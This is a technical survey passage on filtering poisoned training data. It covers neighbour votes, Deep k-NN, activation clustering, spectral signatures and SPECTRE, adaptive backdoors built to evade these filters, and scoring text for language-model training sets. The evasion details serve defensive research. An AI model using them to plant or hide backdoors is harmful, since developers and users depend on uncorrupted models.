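Paudice and colleagues tested the defence on breast cancer records, Spambase emails and handwritten 1s and 7s, with a linear classifier and only 100 training points per run. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the average error by 2.8 on the cancer records, 4.5 on Spambase and 6.0 on the digits. After relabelling, the error was close to its clean level on the first two and very slightly higher on the digits. Without an attack, relabelling raised the error a little because it changed some correct labels.

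A larger k worked better when there was a lot of poison, and a smaller k was slightly better when there was little or none. Raising η made the defence less effective because fewer points had enough agreement among their neighbours. The researchers chose k on a small validation set that the attacker could not poison, so the defender still needs some trusted data.

The attack was also easy for a vote to detect because it tends to flip points far from the dividing line, where nearly all the neighbours still have the flipped point's original label. The study did not test random flips, which had been harder for the distance filters to find. It also left for future work attackers who avoid conspicuous points or whose poisoned points support one another in the vote.

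### Clean-label poison among another class

A neighbour vote can also detect some poison whose labels are correct, if it compares points in a neural network's internal representation. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced an attack of this kind, called feature collision. The attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular image, the target t, for example a photograph of an aeroplane that should pass for a frog. He takes a real photograph of a frog, b, and alters it to find the image x that minimises

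‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

Here f(x) is the output of the network's last hidden layer, and β balances the two terms. The first term pulls the image towards the aeroplane in feature space, and the second keeps it looking like the frog, so that a human checker labels it a frog.

Developers often keep a pretrained network fixed and train only a linear classifier on its features. To fit the poisoned image's label, the classifier has to put that image on the frog side of its boundary, which usually puts the nearby target there too. In 1,099 trials on photographs of dogs and fish, Shafahi and colleagues succeeded every time with a single poisoned image, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.2% on average.

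Feature collision works less well if the attacker does not know the victim's network, because another network may place the same image elsewhere in feature space. The convex-polytope attack, from *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), therefore surrounds the target with several poisoned images in the feature spaces of several networks at once. If the target lies inside the shape they form, a linear classifier that classifies all of them as frogs must also classify the target as a frog. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) improved the attack by aiming to place the target at the centre of the shape, so that the target is more likely to stay inside it in a different network.

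In all three attacks, the poisoned images have frog labels but lie among aeroplanes in feature space.

### Deep k-NN

In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) designed a filter to find clean-label poisons. It finds each training point's k nearest neighbours in feature space and removes the point unless its label is the most common among them, or tied for most common. Relabelling these points would make no sense, because a poisoned image labelled "frog" does look like a frog.

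They tested the filter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. For feature collision, they made 16 sets of 50 poisoned images and mixed each set with the clean data. For the convex polytope, they made 102 sets of five poisoned images and put each into a set of 500 images, 50 per class, which the defender used to adapt a network pretrained on 48,000 others. They repeated these tests on eight network designs. In both experiments, k equalled the number of images per class, and they counted only poison that succeeded without a defence.

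| Filter | Feature collision: poison removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped | Convex polytope: poison removed | Clean images removed | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 100% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% |
| Distance to centroid | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 50% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 37.5% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% | 29.9% |
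| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% | 33.2% |

Peri and colleagues were surprised that the centroid filter succeeded against the convex polytope attack, but the filter's settings helped. It removed a fixed share of each class, and the figures are consistent with it removing five images per class, the same as the number of poisoned images in the frog-like role. A defender would not normally know that number.

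Defenders using Deep k-NN do not need to know it either, but they do need a network that the poison has not affected. In both experiments, they computed the features with a network trained only on clean images.

### Counting the votes for 50 poisoned points

The vote fails if k is too small, because poisoned points are then compared mainly with one another. Suppose an attacker places 50 images labelled "frog" close together in a region of feature space that otherwise contains only aeroplanes. In the worst case, the 49 nearest neighbours of each poisoned image are the other poisoned images. A correctly labelled aeroplane in the middle of the group may have all 50 as its nearest neighbours.

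| k | Votes on a poisoned image (frog : aeroplane) | Result | Votes on a genuine aeroplane in the group (frog : aeroplane) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 : 0 | kept | 10 : 0 | removed |
| 50 | 49 : 1 | kept | 50 : 0 | removed |
| 98 | 49 : 49 | kept | 50 : 48 | removed |
| 99 | 49 : 50 | removed | 50 : 49 | removed |
| 101 | 49 : 52 | removed | 50 : 51 | kept |

When k is 98 or less, the filter keeps all the poison and deletes the genuine aeroplanes around it, which is worse than using no filter. At k = 101, it removes the poison and keeps the aeroplanes. Peri and colleagues recommend a k greater than twice the number of poisoned points, which for 50 points also means at least 101.

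A defender who doesn't know the exact number of poisoned images can still satisfy this rule by choosing a large k. With k = 5,000, an attacker would need at least 2,501 poisoned images in one region to win the vote, or about 5% of a data set the size of CIFAR-10. In the convex-polytope experiments, the filter performed close to its best from k = 10 upward, twice the number of poisoned images, and stopped every attack once k exceeded 50.

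But k can also be too large. A clean point in a class of N has only N − 1 others to vote for it. Once k reaches 2N − 1, its neighbourhood can include all of them and all N members of another class, so it loses by one vote. This is consistent with the experiments, in which accuracy began to slip when k exceeded twice the class size and fell sharply beyond four times. Peri and colleagues therefore advise setting k between one and two times the class size.

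The count also depends on how many genuine points the surrounding class has. If there were only 40 aeroplanes, the 49 other poisoned images would outnumber them, and increasing k would only add votes from more distant classes. When Peri and colleagues shrank the target's class, the filter stopped fewer attacks once that class had less than about 70% as many images as the others. Copying its images until all classes were the same size restored almost perfect protection. They did not test an attacker who poisons the small class instead, in which case the defender would copy the poison too and give it more votes.

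As with k-NN distance, a large k can make the filter remove small genuine groups. With k = 101, it would remove 50 genuine photographs of frogs if their other nearest neighbours in feature space were all photographs of aeroplanes.

### Features from a network trained on the poison

The choice of network can matter even more than the choice of k. When Shafahi and colleagues let the victim retrain every layer, retraining changed the early layers so that the poisoned frog image lay among the other frogs again. The attack then needed about 50 poisoned images to work reliably. But if a defender computed the neighbours with this retrained network, the poisoned image's neighbours would also be labelled as frogs, and the vote would pass it.

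Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how much such retraining hurts the vote when an attacker flips labels. The attack, called FLIP, plants a backdoor by changing 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and leaves the images unchanged. Dey and Islam scored each image by the share of its neighbours with a different label, then measured how often a random image with a flipped label outscored a random clean one. Guessing would give 0.5.

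For an attack that labelled dogs as cats, the score was 0.546 with features from a network trained on the poisoned labels. That network had learned to place the mislabelled dogs among the cats. The score was 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public network trained on images without labels, and 0.995 with features from a network trained on the correct labels. Ordinary supervised features therefore work well when the labels are clean.

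DINOv2 may have an advantage on CIFAR-10 because its training data contained many similar web photographs. Dey and Islam warn that it may not form useful neighbourhoods for medical scans or satellite images, which they did not test.

Good detection did not always lead to a safe model. With DINOv2 features, the researchers removed the 2,728 images with the highest vote scores and retrained. The dog-to-cat attack still worked in 53.6% of cases, compared with about 95% without a defence. They reduced this to 25.7% by removing the same number of images using a centroid score, which compares an image's similarity to its own class centroid with its similarity to the best-matching other centroid. Both scores use information about other classes, unlike a sphere filter, but the centroid score uses the whole class instead of a few neighbours.

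The neighbour vote was harder to evade. An attacker who knew the defence could place only five flips that stayed below a strict limit on the vote score, compared with 579 below the corresponding limit on the centroid score. When the attacker targeted the centroid score, the vote found 58.5% of the flips and the centroid score found 1.4%. The retrained models were almost equally vulnerable, though. In a related test, the attack succeeded in 22.2% of cases after filtering by the vote and 24.2% after filtering by the centroid score, a difference too small to distinguish from chance over three runs.

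### Overlapping classes

Near a boundary, most of a genuine point's neighbours can belong to another class. In the line example without any flips, the class A point at 4 has its nearest neighbours at 3, 5 and 5.5. Two of them belong to class B, so a vote with k = 3 would relabel or remove the point even though its label is correct.

Paudice and colleagues expected such mistakes to do little harm, because they should affect similar shares of both classes. But the shares can differ if one class is rarer where the two overlap. Suppose 30% of the points in a region belong to class A and 70% to class B, and they are thoroughly mixed. A vote among many neighbours would contradict the labels of nearly all the A points and hardly any of the B points. The defender would lose the genuine A examples and train the classifier to treat the whole region as B.

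Overlap also lets an attacker flip some labels without detection. Dey and Islam counted how many images of one class an attacker could relabel as another and still pass the vote, because at least half of their neighbours already had the new label. They found 265 dogs that could be relabelled as cats, 82 cats that could be relabelled as dogs, and no trucks that could be relabelled as deer. Of the 90 possible pairs, 29 had no such images.

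These counts assume that all the neighbours have correct labels. Once an attacker has flipped many labels in one region, the flipped points have neighbours with matching flipped labels, which helps them pass the filter, as in the example with 50 poisoned images. The attacker may therefore get more flipped points past the filter than the counts suggest.

The researchers attacked four pairs and filtered the data by the centroid score. The attack then worked in only 0.2% of cases on the truck-deer pair, which had a count of zero possible hidden flips. On the other three pairs, with counts of 72, 82 and 265, it still worked in about 24% of cases each. The count may therefore help a defender recognise pairs that are easy to protect, but only one of the four pairs had a count of zero.

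### Comparisons on other data

In a 2021 study, Müller and colleagues compared the neighbour vote with k-NN distance, the local outlier factor and their own defence, which removes points whose labels a trained classifier considers unlikely. They used seven data sets, including Spambase, breast cancer records and several image tasks. Poison from an optimised attack made up 10% of the training data. Their version of the vote removed points instead of relabelling them. It used ten neighbours and required 60% of them to agree.

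The study reports the errors as shares of the whole training set, as its figures for random removal show. The table converts the average errors into shares of the poisoned data and of the clean data.

| Filter | Poison missed | Clean points removed |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour vote | 18% | 3.4% |
| k-NN distance | 36% | 5.2% |
| Local outlier factor | 31% | 4.1% |
| Müller and colleagues' defence | 22% | 1.8% |

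The vote missed half as much poison as k-NN distance, even though the two distance-based filters had trusted data and the vote did not. It also missed slightly less than the researchers' own method, although they say their defence improved both kinds of error by at least 50%. But their method removed about half as many clean points as the vote did.

The averages combine very different results from individual data sets. The vote made no mistakes on one pair of clothing classes from Fashion-MNIST. On Spambase, it missed about half of the poison and removed 11% of the clean emails. Relabelling had almost completely undone the damage on Spambase in experiments by Paudice and colleagues, but they used a different attack and chose k for each data set, while Müller and colleagues kept the same settings throughout. The training sets had only 100 to 300 points, and none of the attacks was designed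 to evade the filters.

Deep k-NN found far less poison in a 2026 test than in the original one. *SAGE*, which also tested its researchers' own defence, used 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and three clean-label attacks at three strengths. With k = 5,000, Deep k-NN found on average between 19 and 219 of the 500 poisoned images, and 46–91% of the images it removed were clean.

Poisoned images cannot have outvoted the clean ones here, because 500 is far below the 2,501 needed. Most of the poisoned images probably lay closer to their own class than to the target's class, so the vote matched their labels. The Bullseye Polytope results fit this explanation. The number of poisoned images found rose from 65 to 176 and then 219 as the attacker made larger changes to each image, which can move it further towards the target.

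Deep k-NN reduced the success of Bullseye Polytope from 95–100% to between 0 and 20%, over 20 trials at each strength. Removing only part of the poison may have been enough if the attack relied mainly on the images that had moved furthest. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Deep k-NN found 78 of 250 poisoned images and reduced the attack's success only from 30% to 20%.

The results against Gradient Matching, an attack on networks trained from scratch, are harder to interpret. Deep k-NN reduced the attack's success rate from 75–100% to 5–10%, but accuracy also fell from about 95% to 90%. The filter removed fewer than 250 of the 50,000 images, too few to explain that drop in accuracy. The models with and without the filter may have differed in some other way, which could also have weakened the attack.

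SAGE's own filter also decides whether each new image is poisoned by a vote among 22 checked images, two of which are poisoned. The checked images most similar to the new one count most. On average, the filter found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, but 35–51% of the images it removed were clean. SAGE's researchers did not test it against attackers who make their poisoned images less alike.

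Deep k-NN was also unreliable outside image classification. *Trust Under Siege* (2025) tested it on Android malware detectors. Against an indiscriminate attack, the filter helped a linear support vector machine and a neural network but not the other models. Against an attack meant to let particular malware through, it did not help the support vector machine, and the attack succeeded more often against the neural network with the filter than without it. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, detected much less malware after filtering, even when the training data contained no poison.

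## Outlier removal in a neural network's learned features

A backdoor trigger may change only a small part of an image, which makes it hard to find by measuring distances between raw images. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed this on a face-recognition system trained on about 600,000 photographs. One attack blended a pair of purple glasses faintly into photographs and labelled them as the person the attacker wanted to impersonate. With 57 such images, the system identified more than 90% of the faces with these glasses as that person. In another attack, five variations of a single photograph were enough.

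One filter removed the 5% of training images farthest from the average training image, or about 30,000 photographs. It caught none of the poisoned images from either attack.

A rough calculation shows why raw pixel distances reveal little about poisoning. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1 and has a standard deviation of 0.25. A typical image's squared distance from the average image is then 3,072 × 0.0625 = 192. Repainting one pixel changes three of the numbers and can add at most 3 to the squared distance, less than an ordinary difference in lighting adds.

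### What the network adds

Later filters measure distance in a network's internal representation. The network chooses a label for an image using the numbers that a late layer computes, known as the image's features or activations. Suppose a photograph of a truck with one coloured pixel is labelled "deer". The picture still shows wheels and a cab, so the network can fit the label only if its signal for the pixel outweighs its signals for the truck. Photographs of real deer do not produce the pixel signal, so the two kinds of image labelled "deer" can lie far apart in feature space.

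Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) give another possible reason in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. The trigger has little to do with the ordinary task, so the network may learn it as a separate shortcut, and nothing in training pushes the network to represent poisoned and clean images similarly.

The defender therefore needs a network that has learned the backdoor, whereas Deep k-NN needs one that the poison has not affected. The defender also needs the training images to contain a trigger for the network to amplify. Dey and Islam's label-flipping attack added no trigger to the images, which may be why features learned from the poisoned labels hardly revealed the attack.

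### Activation clustering

A different group, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, divides each class in two and checks whether one part is poison:

1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Record the activations of the last hidden layer for every training point, and group them by label.
3. Reduce each point's activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions in the data.
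4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every point to the nearer of two cluster averages and recomputes the averages until they settle.
5. Decide which cluster, if either, is poison.
6. Remove the poison and retrain, or correct its labels and continue training.

The fifth step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class. Chen's group offers three tests for this step. The most reliable one trains a new model without the suspected cluster and then uses it to classify that cluster. Let l be the number of points the new model assigns to their original label, and p the number it assigns to the most common other label. The cluster counts as poison if l/p is below 1. The test works because a model trained without the poison will usually classify a stop sign labelled as a speed limit as a stop sign.

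The other two tests avoid retraining. The first flags a cluster if its share of the class is smaller than the largest share an attacker could plausibly control. The second uses the silhouette score, which is high when points lie much closer to their own cluster than to the other one.

On MNIST with 10% poison, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels reached only 58.6%. Accuracy was still 99.9% on a more varied class, which the researchers made by merging 7s, 8s and 9s and poisoned with 4s, 5s and 6s.

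The tests were compared on ten classes, each with and without poison. The ratio l/p was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. Cluster size was less reliable, because a clean class of 4s split 30 to 70 and a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 29 to 71. The silhouette score of the warning signs was 0.09 both with and without poison.

All these experiments used a lot of poison. On the traffic signs, the backdoor did not work when poison made up 10% or less of the target class. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how the filter handles attacks that need only a few dozen images.

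### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction instead of a cluster. Their filter applies the idea behind the variance filters, that coordinated poison raises the variance along one direction, to learned features:

1. Train a network on all the data.
2. For each class, compute the features R(x) of every image x with that label, and subtract their average R̄.
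3. Find the top singular vector v of these centred features, which is the direction along which they vary most.
4. Give each image the score τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the images with the highest scores from each class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.
6. Retrain the network from the beginning.

If an image's centred features are (3, 4) and v is (0, 1), its score is 4² = 16. The 3 does not affect the score because that component is perpendicular to v.

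The fifth step needs an estimate of the poison fraction. In this work, ε is the number of poisoned images divided by the number of clean images with the target label. Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training images, so ε = 5% means 250 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the whole training set. The defender does not know which class the attacker chose, so the filter removes 375 images from each of the ten classes. At most 250 of the 3,750 removed images are poisoned, so the filter also removes at least 3,500 clean images, or 7% of the clean data. If the defender expected only 50 poisoned images, the filter would remove 75 images from the target class and leave at least 175 of the 250 poisoned ones.

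Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which such a direction is enough. Suppose the clean and the poisoned features in a class both have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and the poison makes up a share ε of the class. If the squared distance between the two group averages is at least

6σ²/ε,

some threshold on the projection along v misplaces less than a share ε of each group. The gap between the averages then contributes so much variance that v must point roughly along it.

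The condition is harder to meet when there is less poison. The averages must lie about 11σ apart when ε = 5%, and about 24σ apart when ε = 1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may also work with smaller gaps. Still, attackers can often succeed with little poison. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every backdoor tested in models of program code worked 100% of the time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%.

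In Tran and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the poison left a visible trace. Adding poisoned car images to the cat class raised the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, from 1,017 to 1,884. The second-largest rose only from 892 to 1,031.

The triggers were single pixels or small shapes. In the weakest of the main results, with 250 poisoned images labelled "bird", the filter missed 57. The backdoor's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. In most of the other main results, the filter missed fewer than ten poisoned images. Accuracy on clean images stayed at 92–93%. Merging cats and dogs into a class of "pets", to make the clean images more varied, did not defeat the filter.

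The same method failed on the raw pixels. The results may look better than they should because the researchers reported the layer where the filter removed the most poison on average. A defender could not choose a layer that way without knowing which images were poisoned.

### SPECTRE: correcting for the natural spread

The direction in which a class varies most may be unrelated to the poison. Suppose 5,000 clean images have a variance of 100 along direction A and 1 along direction B. An attacker adds 125 images that lie 10 units out along B. The variance along B rises only to about 3.4, so the top singular vector still points along A. The filter then removes clean images that are extreme along A and keeps the poisoned ones.

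*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) first whitens the features, rescaling them so that clean data would vary equally in every direction. In the example, dividing the coordinate along A by 10 lowers its variance to 1, which leaves B with the greatest variance, 3.4. The poisoned images then score about 95 along B, and the clean ones about 1 on average.

The defender has to do this without knowing which images are clean. Whitening with the ordinary covariance, which describes the spread in all directions, does not solve the problem. It would make the variance of the mixed data 1 in every direction, including B, and no direction would stand out. SPECTRE therefore estimates the clean mean and covariance with a robust method, published by Diakonikolas and colleagues in 2017, that limits the influence of a small share of bad points. The filter works as follows:

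1. Train a network on all the data, and collect the features of the images with the target label.
2. Keep only the k directions along which these features vary most.
3. Estimate the clean mean μ and covariance Σ robustly.
4. Whiten each feature vector h, which gives z = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ).
5. Score each whitened point, remove the 1.5εn with the highest scores, where n is the number of images in the class, and retrain.

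In the second step, a small k may discard the direction that contains the poison, but a large k makes the estimate unreliable. Robust estimation in d dimensions needs on the order of d²/ε² points, and the features had 4,096 dimensions, but each class had only 5,000 images. The researchers choose the k that gives the highest average score when they whiten with the data left after filtering. They use the same rule to find the target class, and it identified the correct class for every attack with a success rate above 33%.

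The score comes from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019). With S for the covariance of the whitened data, I for the identity matrix and ‖S‖ for the largest variance in any direction, it is

τ(z) = zᵀQz / trace(Q), where Q = exp(α(S − I)/(‖S‖ − 1)).

The matrix Q gives more weight to directions with more variance. With α = 0, all directions count equally, and the score is the squared length of z divided by k. With a very large α, only the top direction counts, as in spectral signatures. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, so the top direction counts about 55 (e⁴) times as much as a direction with the clean variance of 1. Directions with variance in between also contribute, which helps when an attacker spreads the poison over several triggers.

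The table shows how often a single-pixel backdoor made the network classify CIFAR-10 trucks as deer after each filter. In the three-trigger attack, each poisoned training image contained one of three trigger pixels, and the attacker added all three to each test image.

| Triggers | Poisoned images | No filter | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
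| 1 | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 250 | 90.8% | 36.7% | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 125 | 61.6% | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.0% |

With one trigger and 125 poisoned images, the two older filters made the backdoor more successful than it was without a defence. They removed clean images of deer and left most of the poisoned ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also cites the single-pixel backdoor on CIFAR-10 as a case where the features separate poorly.

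Robust whitening accounts for much of SPECTRE's advantage. In a test with one trigger and 125 poisoned images, the filter removed none of them without whitening, 51 when whitening used the ordinary covariance, and 124 when it used the robust covariance. SPECTRE also found all the poison in a set of clean-label backdoors, even with only 62 poisoned images.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The clustering filter removed only a random selection of images from the suspicious cluster, so it could miss poisoned images even if the clusters were correct. All the filters were also given the true number of poisoned images, although Hayase and colleagues report that the number of images removed had little effect on SPECTRE's performance.

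### Backdoors whose features overlap with clean ones

All three filters assume that poisoned and clean images with the same label separate in feature space, which Qi and colleagues call latent separability. Some backdoors do not satisfy this assumption. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on an attack whose poisoned images have plausible labels and show no trigger. The researchers specified which class to examine, and the filter could flag 135 images in that class, which contained 100 poisoned ones. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half for one pair. The poisoned features in this attack were hardly separate from the clean ones.

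Qi and colleagues then built two adaptive backdoors to reduce the separation. Their attacker could add poisoned data but could not control training. The table gives the share of 150 poisoned images that each filter found on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The first six rows show older attacks, and the last two show the adaptive ones.

| Backdoor | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
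|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNet) | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended image | 53.8% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Different trigger for each image (ISSBA) | 63.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Different trigger for each image (Dynamic) | 87.8% | 30.6% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label | 94.4% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Works only on one source class | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% |
| Adaptive, blended | 13.3% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive, patch | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

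The adaptive patch backdoor worked in 97.5% of cases without a filter and in 94.8% after SPECTRE filtered the data. The adaptive blended backdoor worked in 76.5% and 69.0% of cases, respectively. SCAn, a fourth filter of this type, found none of the poison from either attack.

Even on the older attacks, removing most of the poison did not always disable the backdoor. Spectral signatures removed nearly 88% of the Dynamic images, leaving about 18 on average, and the backdoor still worked in 72.4% of cases. Where activation clustering averaged near one third, it probably found nearly all the poison in one run and none in the other two. The success rates after filtering fit this explanation.

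The small amount of poison alone does not explain why the adaptive attacks evaded detection. SPECTRE still found 84% of the poisoned images when the ordinary blended attack was cut to 50 of them. But the adaptive attacks became noticeably easier to detect when the number of poisoned images approached 1,000, because the network then learned a strong signal for the trigger.

The features of the poisoned and clean images did not overlap completely. Qi and colleagues knew which images were poisoned, and when they used this knowledge to fit the plane that best separated the two groups, some difference remained. A better filter might use that difference, but it would have to find the plane without that knowledge. The results refute the assumption that separation always occurs, but they do not show that poisoned data alone can produce a backdoor with no trace in the features.

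### Can a backdoor be told apart from a natural feature?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, make a more general objection. They argue that unless the defender assumes something about the clean data or the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from any other feature of the data. Their argument has three premises:

1. The guarantees of robust statistics depend on knowing the structure of clean data, for example that it is roughly Gaussian. Nobody has a comparable description of how natural images are distributed.
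2. An attacker can use a trigger that already occurs in the data. The researchers pasted hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and left the correct label, "cat". Adding a hat to another image then pushed the network towards "cat".
3. Some triggers exist without any attack. In the ordinary ImageNet data, pasting a tennis ball onto a photograph can make a network classify the whole image as "tennis ball". On CIFAR-10, antlers make other images more likely to count as deer.

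Suppose two collections contain the same images of cats in hats, but an attacker planted the hats in one, and the cat owners in the other liked hats. Every calculation on the images gives the same result for both collections, so no filter can accept one and reject the other.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports an experiment consistent with the third premise. The researchers searched normally trained networks for triggers and tested activation clustering on images that contained them. The silhouette scores of sets with and without such images overlapped, and many purely clean sets scored higher. The training data was not poisoned, so the experiment shows that natural triggers may not stand out but does not show that a filter missed an attack.

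The argument concerns only what a defender can learn from the data themselves. A defender who knows that a single account uploaded all the cats with hats has other evidence. It also doesn't imply that every trigger resembles a natural feature, and many of the triggers above are artificial patches. But expecting an artificial trigger is already an assumption about the attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by assumptions of this kind:

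| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean features separate | An adaptive attacker makes them overlap |
| The trigger is small or has a particular form | The attacker uses a hat |
| Poison does not help the model on clean data | A clean-label attack uses poison that does help |
| Features shared by many clean examples are enough for good accuracy | The task depends on rare features |

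Deep Partition Aggregation, the voting method with a guarantee, relies on the last assumption.

### Assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, based on the attack's success. They treat a feature φ as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "contains cat ears" or "contains the trigger". Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with the feature when exactly k other examples with it are in the training set. The output here is a margin, which is higher when the model is more confident in the label given in the data. The strength of the feature is

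s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from one more training example. If 100 examples give an average margin of 2.00 and 101 give 2.05, the strength at 100 is 0.05.

Suppose p training examples contain the trigger, and the defender trains many models on random subsets that each contain a share a of the data. The researchers assume that at k = ap, the trigger is stronger than every other feature that occurs in p examples, by at least a margin δ. They justify this by the shape of g. Without poison, the model should fail to give triggered images the attacker's label, so g(0) is low. A successful attack makes g(p) high, so g must rise somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to look for the weaker one first.

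However, g may not rise at the point where it is measured. In one experiment with 5% poison, half the data already contained so many poisoned images that adding more made almost no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. This measure separated poisoned from clean images with a score of only 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. Training on 30% of the data at a time raised the score to 0.99.

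To turn the assumption into a filter, they proceed as follows:

1. Train 100,000 models, each on a random half of the training set.
2. For each training image, estimate how much the presence of every other image raises or lowers the models' output on it. A linear formula approximates these effects.
3. Search for groups of images that strongly support one another, using several group sizes because p is unknown.
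4. Score each image by how often it appears in the groups, remove the top 10% and retrain.

If the linear approximation is accurate enough and the strength assumption holds, the best group of size p is the set of poisoned images. Finding that group is NP-hard in general, so the third step uses 1,000 local searches for each size and may miss it.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 images that contain the trigger, so higher is better. It covers four of the eight experiments. "Self-paced" is a 2021 defence that assumes poisoned examples do not improve the model's performance on clean data.

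| Poison | No filter | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | Self-paced | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Wrong labels, 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | – | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Clean-label, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Simpler clean-label, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

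The new filter was the only one that worked in all eight experiments. The self-paced defence did slightly better in six of them, but it left much of the backdoor in place in the last experiment shown here. The new filter lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

SPECTRE's failure is surprising given its near-perfect results against the older attacks in the other two studies. Khaddaj and colleagues ran its published code but do not explain the difference. They used a different network and much more poison, so SPECTRE's earlier success may not hold in other set-ups.

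Most defenders cannot train 100,000 models to clean one data set. The filter also removes 10% of the images even when none are poisoned, and the strongest feature in clean data must be genuine. The researchers give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because a few more photographs of the breed quickly improve accuracy on it.

### Isolated points in gradient space

EPIc (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) instead assumes that the gradients of effective poisoned images become isolated. It targets attacks that slightly alter correctly labelled images to make the network misclassify a chosen target. Yang and colleagues argue that only some of the altered images influence the model as the attacker intends, and that the gradients of this subset move away from those of their own class.

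The filter therefore works during training. At regular intervals, as the gradients change, it picks representative images, assigns every other image to the representative with the most similar gradient, and removes representatives with no other images assigned to them. The method does not need a fully trained network that has learned the backdoor, or a single direction shared by all the poisoned images. In principle, though, an attacker could give poisoned images similar gradients so that none is isolated, as in the attacks on k-NN filters.

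Rare genuine images can look as isolated as poisoned ones, which would explain why EPIc also removed so many photographs of blond men in the 2025 test by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues.

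## Filtering the training data of language and image-text models

Most of the filters described so far compare an example with others that have the same label, but most text used to train a language model has no labels. The model first learns to predict the next word of web pages, books and code, and later learns from pairs of requests and answers. A defender therefore has no class centroid to measure from and no neighbours' labels to count, and must judge each text against all the others.

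Outlier filtering is hard for language models because ordinary training text is so varied. Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 requests with answers, contains spelling corrections, haikus, database queries and questions about the structure of the atom. A database query is far from a haiku by almost any measure, but both belong in the data.

### How to score a text

The closest counterpart to the earlier filters uses embeddings. A network already trained on other text turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The defender can then run any distance filter on the embeddings. But embeddings mostly reflect a text's subject, so poison on an everyday subject lies among genuine texts about it.

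A defender can also measure how improbable a language model finds the text. If p(x_t) is the probability that the model gives to the t-th word after reading the words before it, the score of a text with L words is

−(1/L) × (log p(x_1) + log p(x_2) + … + log p(x_L)).

Real models work with fragments of words, but the calculation is the same. If every word in a 20-word sentence has a probability of 0.1, the sentence's score is 2.30. If an attacker inserts a made-up trigger word with a probability of one in 100 million, the score rises to 3.07, and the sentence may stand out. In a 1,000-word document, the same trigger only raises the score from 2.30 to 2.32. The defender could look at the least probable word instead of the average, but misspellings, surnames and serial numbers are improbable too. Poisoned text that is fluent and contains no strange trigger has an ordinary score by either measure.

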